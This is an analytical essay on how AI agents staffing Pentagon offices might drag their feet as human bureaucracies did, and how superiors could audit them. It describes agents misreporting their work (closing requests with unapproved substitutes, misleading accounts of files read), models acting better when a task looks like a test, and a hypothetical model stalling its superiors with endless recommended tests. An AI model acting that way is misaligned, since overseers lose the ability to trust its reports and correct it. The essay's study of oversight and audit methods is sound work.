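The company that developed the model can also impose limits. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded freedom to use AI for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

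Both sides in that dispute knew what they disagreed about, so it resembles the chiefs' open opposition to Clinton in 1993 more than foot-dragging. A developer's limit would lead to foot-dragging if a model quietly did less than it could on the tasks the limit covered. In the British tests, reluctant models often refused openly instead.

An old limit in an agent's instructions is also fairly easy to remove once someone finds it. The Army staff of 1949 responded to each defeat by adding a new limit, such as a narrow definition of "specialist". Agents would probably need a lasting aim to keep adding limits this way, because they would have to remember which outcome the limits are meant to protect.

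### Letting a request lapse in procedure

AI agents should be better than people at some of the work that failed when the Marines' request for mine-resistant trucks lapsed. Canter once received a task that was already weeks overdue because several wrong offices had each held it for days. He expects an AI tool with access to organization charts and regulations to send work to the right office faster and more accurately than a person. Software can also list every unanswered request each morning, so fewer should get lost between offices.

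Reminders don't help, however, once an agent has marked a request as finished. An agent could mark an unfinished request this way by misjudging its own work, much as the Marine working group reported "no issues" with a stalled request. The superior would see a short list of open requests and might conclude that the work was being done efficiently.

Poor memory could make this worse. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that AI models in experiments at the US Army War College had no reliable memory beyond the text they could take in at once. The system in their 2025 war games ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Newer agents can keep notes between sessions, but a wrong note may do more harm than a missing one because it gives the next agent no reason to check again.

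Canter's overdue task had another problem that better software wouldn't have solved. The department's deputy had signed it days before leaving office and hadn't named a contact. An AI-run office could send such an order to the right place and still have no person to ask whether it mattered.

### Supplying a lesser substitute

An AI agent would often face a choice like the Marine Corps's between mine-resistant trucks and armored Humvees, in which the requested option is unavailable or difficult and an easier one exists.

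Openly offering an easier substitute for what was requested is good staff work. It becomes a problem when an agent records the substitute as fulfilling the request without checking with the requester. An agent needs no hidden aim to do this. If its instructions or training reward closing requests, a substitute that lets it close one looks like success.

The superior would see a file with a sensible explanation, and he might not question it. In a war game at the Army War College in July 2025, officers asked an AI system for a plan. The plan did not account for limits on their resources, which the officers discovered about half an hour later. One of them still deferred to the system: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it comes from one team. But those officers were looking at the plan, while a superior in an AI-run organization would never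 open most of the files.

### Rationing through standards and priorities

The Air Force could limit the supply of drone crews because it decided who was allowed to fly. AI agents would mostly apply standards that people had written, but they might apply them more rigidly than people do, and in many places at once.

The Army has a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. It relies on a selected set of approved documents, which should make it more accurate than a recruiter's memory. But if one of those documents were out of date, every recruiter who asked about it could get the same wrong answer, whereas a confused sergeant would misinform only his own office.

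An AI-run organization that was short of computing capacity could also neglect some orders unintentionally. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expects capacity to be a serious problem and wants to match the size of each model to its task, Harper reports. An order that seemed routine might then go to a small model and get worse staff work than one that interested the secretary.

A superior who asked about any single refusal would get an answer that cited a real rule. He would notice the rationing only by counting many decisions. A model's preferences could bias those decisions without any plan. But inventing a new standard to protect an old practice, and defending it whenever a superior objected, would require a goal that lasted over time.

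### Putting study, training and certification first

Delay benefits people who expect to still be in their jobs when an order lapses. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent gains nothing from outlasting a secretary of defense. Agents also tend to declare work finished too early.

AI agents' speed also makes long preparation harder to justify. MeriTalk reports that an Army captain who builds AI tools said one agent had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. In 2010 the Pentagon asked for ten months to complete a study. A staff that can finish one over a weekend can't easily ask for that long. A superior is more likely to receive a study too soon, from an agent that hasn't read all the evidence.

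People could still delay an AI-run organization. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. A coordinating council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, which may be true, and the Government Accountability Office also found a staff shortage. If an AI-run organization needed an office like this to certify its work, an order could stall there however fast the agents were.

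A model that did have a lasting aim could easily exploit this form by recommending one more test each time its superiors were ready to act, since each recommendation would sound prudent. The existing experiments are too short to show whether any model would keep this up for months.

### Checking files and asking the requesters

Several of these forms would leave tidy records and no obvious problem, so a superior would have to look for one. In a hypothetical AI-run office that handles 2,000 requests a month, he could miss the 60 (3%) that were wrongly closed as "met by a substitute".

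The superior tells someone to read 50 files at random. The 60 wrongly closed files are 3% of the total, so the chance of finding none of them is 0.97 to the 50th power, or about 22%. That assumes the reader recognizes every wrong closure. Each file contains the agent's own explanation, and if the reader wrongly accepts it half the time, the chance of finding nothing rises to 47%.

Suppose the office closed 300 requests with substitutes that month, whether or not the substitutes were justified. The superior could do better by having the reader check only those 300, or by sending everyone who made a request a short message asking whether they received what they had asked for. The table compares the checks, treating each file or reply as an independent draw.

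| Check | Chance of missing all 60 |
|---|---|
| Read 50 random files | 22% |
| Read 50 random files, recognizing half of the wrong closures | 47% |
| Read 100 random files | 5% |
| Read 20 of the 300 files closed with a substitute | 1% |
| Ask all 2,000 requesters, with one in ten replying | 0.2% |

Asking the requesters works well because it reaches all 60 people concerned, and they know something that isn't in the file. If one in ten replies, the superior should hear from about six of them. Someone reading 50 random files would expect to find one or two wrong closures and might dismiss them as accidents.

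Requesters are not always reliable sources. Some will complain about a substitute that was good enough, and others will have moved on, as Hejlik's unit did when it left Iraq. In an AI-run organization, the request may also have come from an AI agent. The superior then has to find the person the request was for, because a second agent might consult the same mistaken record.

### One model in every office

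A superior can have an AI staff repeat the same work, an option no secretary of the Army had. He could give the agents the same order 100 times, swap the names of two requesters in half of the runs, and see whether the agents handled the order differently. Because a model may behave better when a task looks like a test, he would learn most from material that looked like ordinary work.

Checking ordinary work afterward depends on records. The National Archives advises agencies to keep a record of AI use and its results when they rely on AI in making decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. But in April 2026 Pentagon personnel were using their agents about 180,000 times a week. If a person needed ten minutes to check one session, which is a guess, checking a week's sessions would take 30,000 hours, or 750 people working full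 time. Checking a 1% sample would still take about eight.

AI could read the records too, but an AI checker may share the fault it is meant to find. In the human cases, people such as Roy Davenport who disagreed with a staff kept exposing what it was doing. If one model filled every office, the organization could lose most of this disagreement.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of three offices has a 10% chance of misreading a vague order. If they err independently, all three will misread only one order in 1,000, and comparing their replies will usually expose a mistake. If all three use the same model and always read the order the same way, they will all misread one order in ten, and their replies will agree.

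Canter briefly mentions the risk of "homogenized thought". Wilcox and Metcalf give a small example of an AI system failing to fill a gap in people's thinking. In an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack, Army students left Taiwan out of their policy proposals, and the AI didn't bring it up. This was a demanding test because the exercise materials didn't mention Taiwan, but an experienced instructor noticed the omission.

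The Pentagon has some protection against depending on one model. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which until then had offered Google's Gemini, and an official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid being locked into one supplier. Using several models helps only where they make different mistakes. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, models from several developers gave misleading accounts of which files they had read, so a second company's model might not reliably catch that fault.

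### Better obedience or unnoticed drift

There is a good case that an AI-run organization would obey better than the services did. AI agents would not have the kind of stake in an old practice that Kenneth Royall had in segregation. Canter thinks AI tools suit tasks that need a "lack of ego", such as cutting unnecessary offices out of a decision. If an agent goes wrong, its superiors can correct its instructions, and it would have no allies in Congress to defend it.

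This argument depends on foot-dragging coming mainly from what the staff want. That explanation fits the Army in 1949 quite well, but it fits the lapse with the Marines' trucks less well, since divided responsibility and bad reporting may have caused it. Removing the staff's interests would not remove those causes.

The opposing view is that such an organization would drift from its orders without anyone noticing. Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* argues that people should worry less about autonomous robots and more about error-prone systems inside bureaucracies. It cites +972 Magazine's account of Lavender, a system Israel used to select people to bomb in Gaza. According to one of the magazine's military sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10%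 of cases.

This view assumes that people stop checking results once the output seems good enough. The Lavender account supports it, but that account comes from disaffected sources and concerns wartime decisions that officers were under pressure to make quickly, whereas a personnel office has more time. Army Cyber Command's daily checks are evidence against it, although the command's program began only in April 2026 and its commander plans to let the agents do more on their own.

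A superior has more control over whether people keep checking than over what a model learns in training. He can pay for readers, count results and write to the requesters. But a secretary who has promised that AI will make his department more efficient could be as reluctant to look closely as Louis Johnson was in September 1949.
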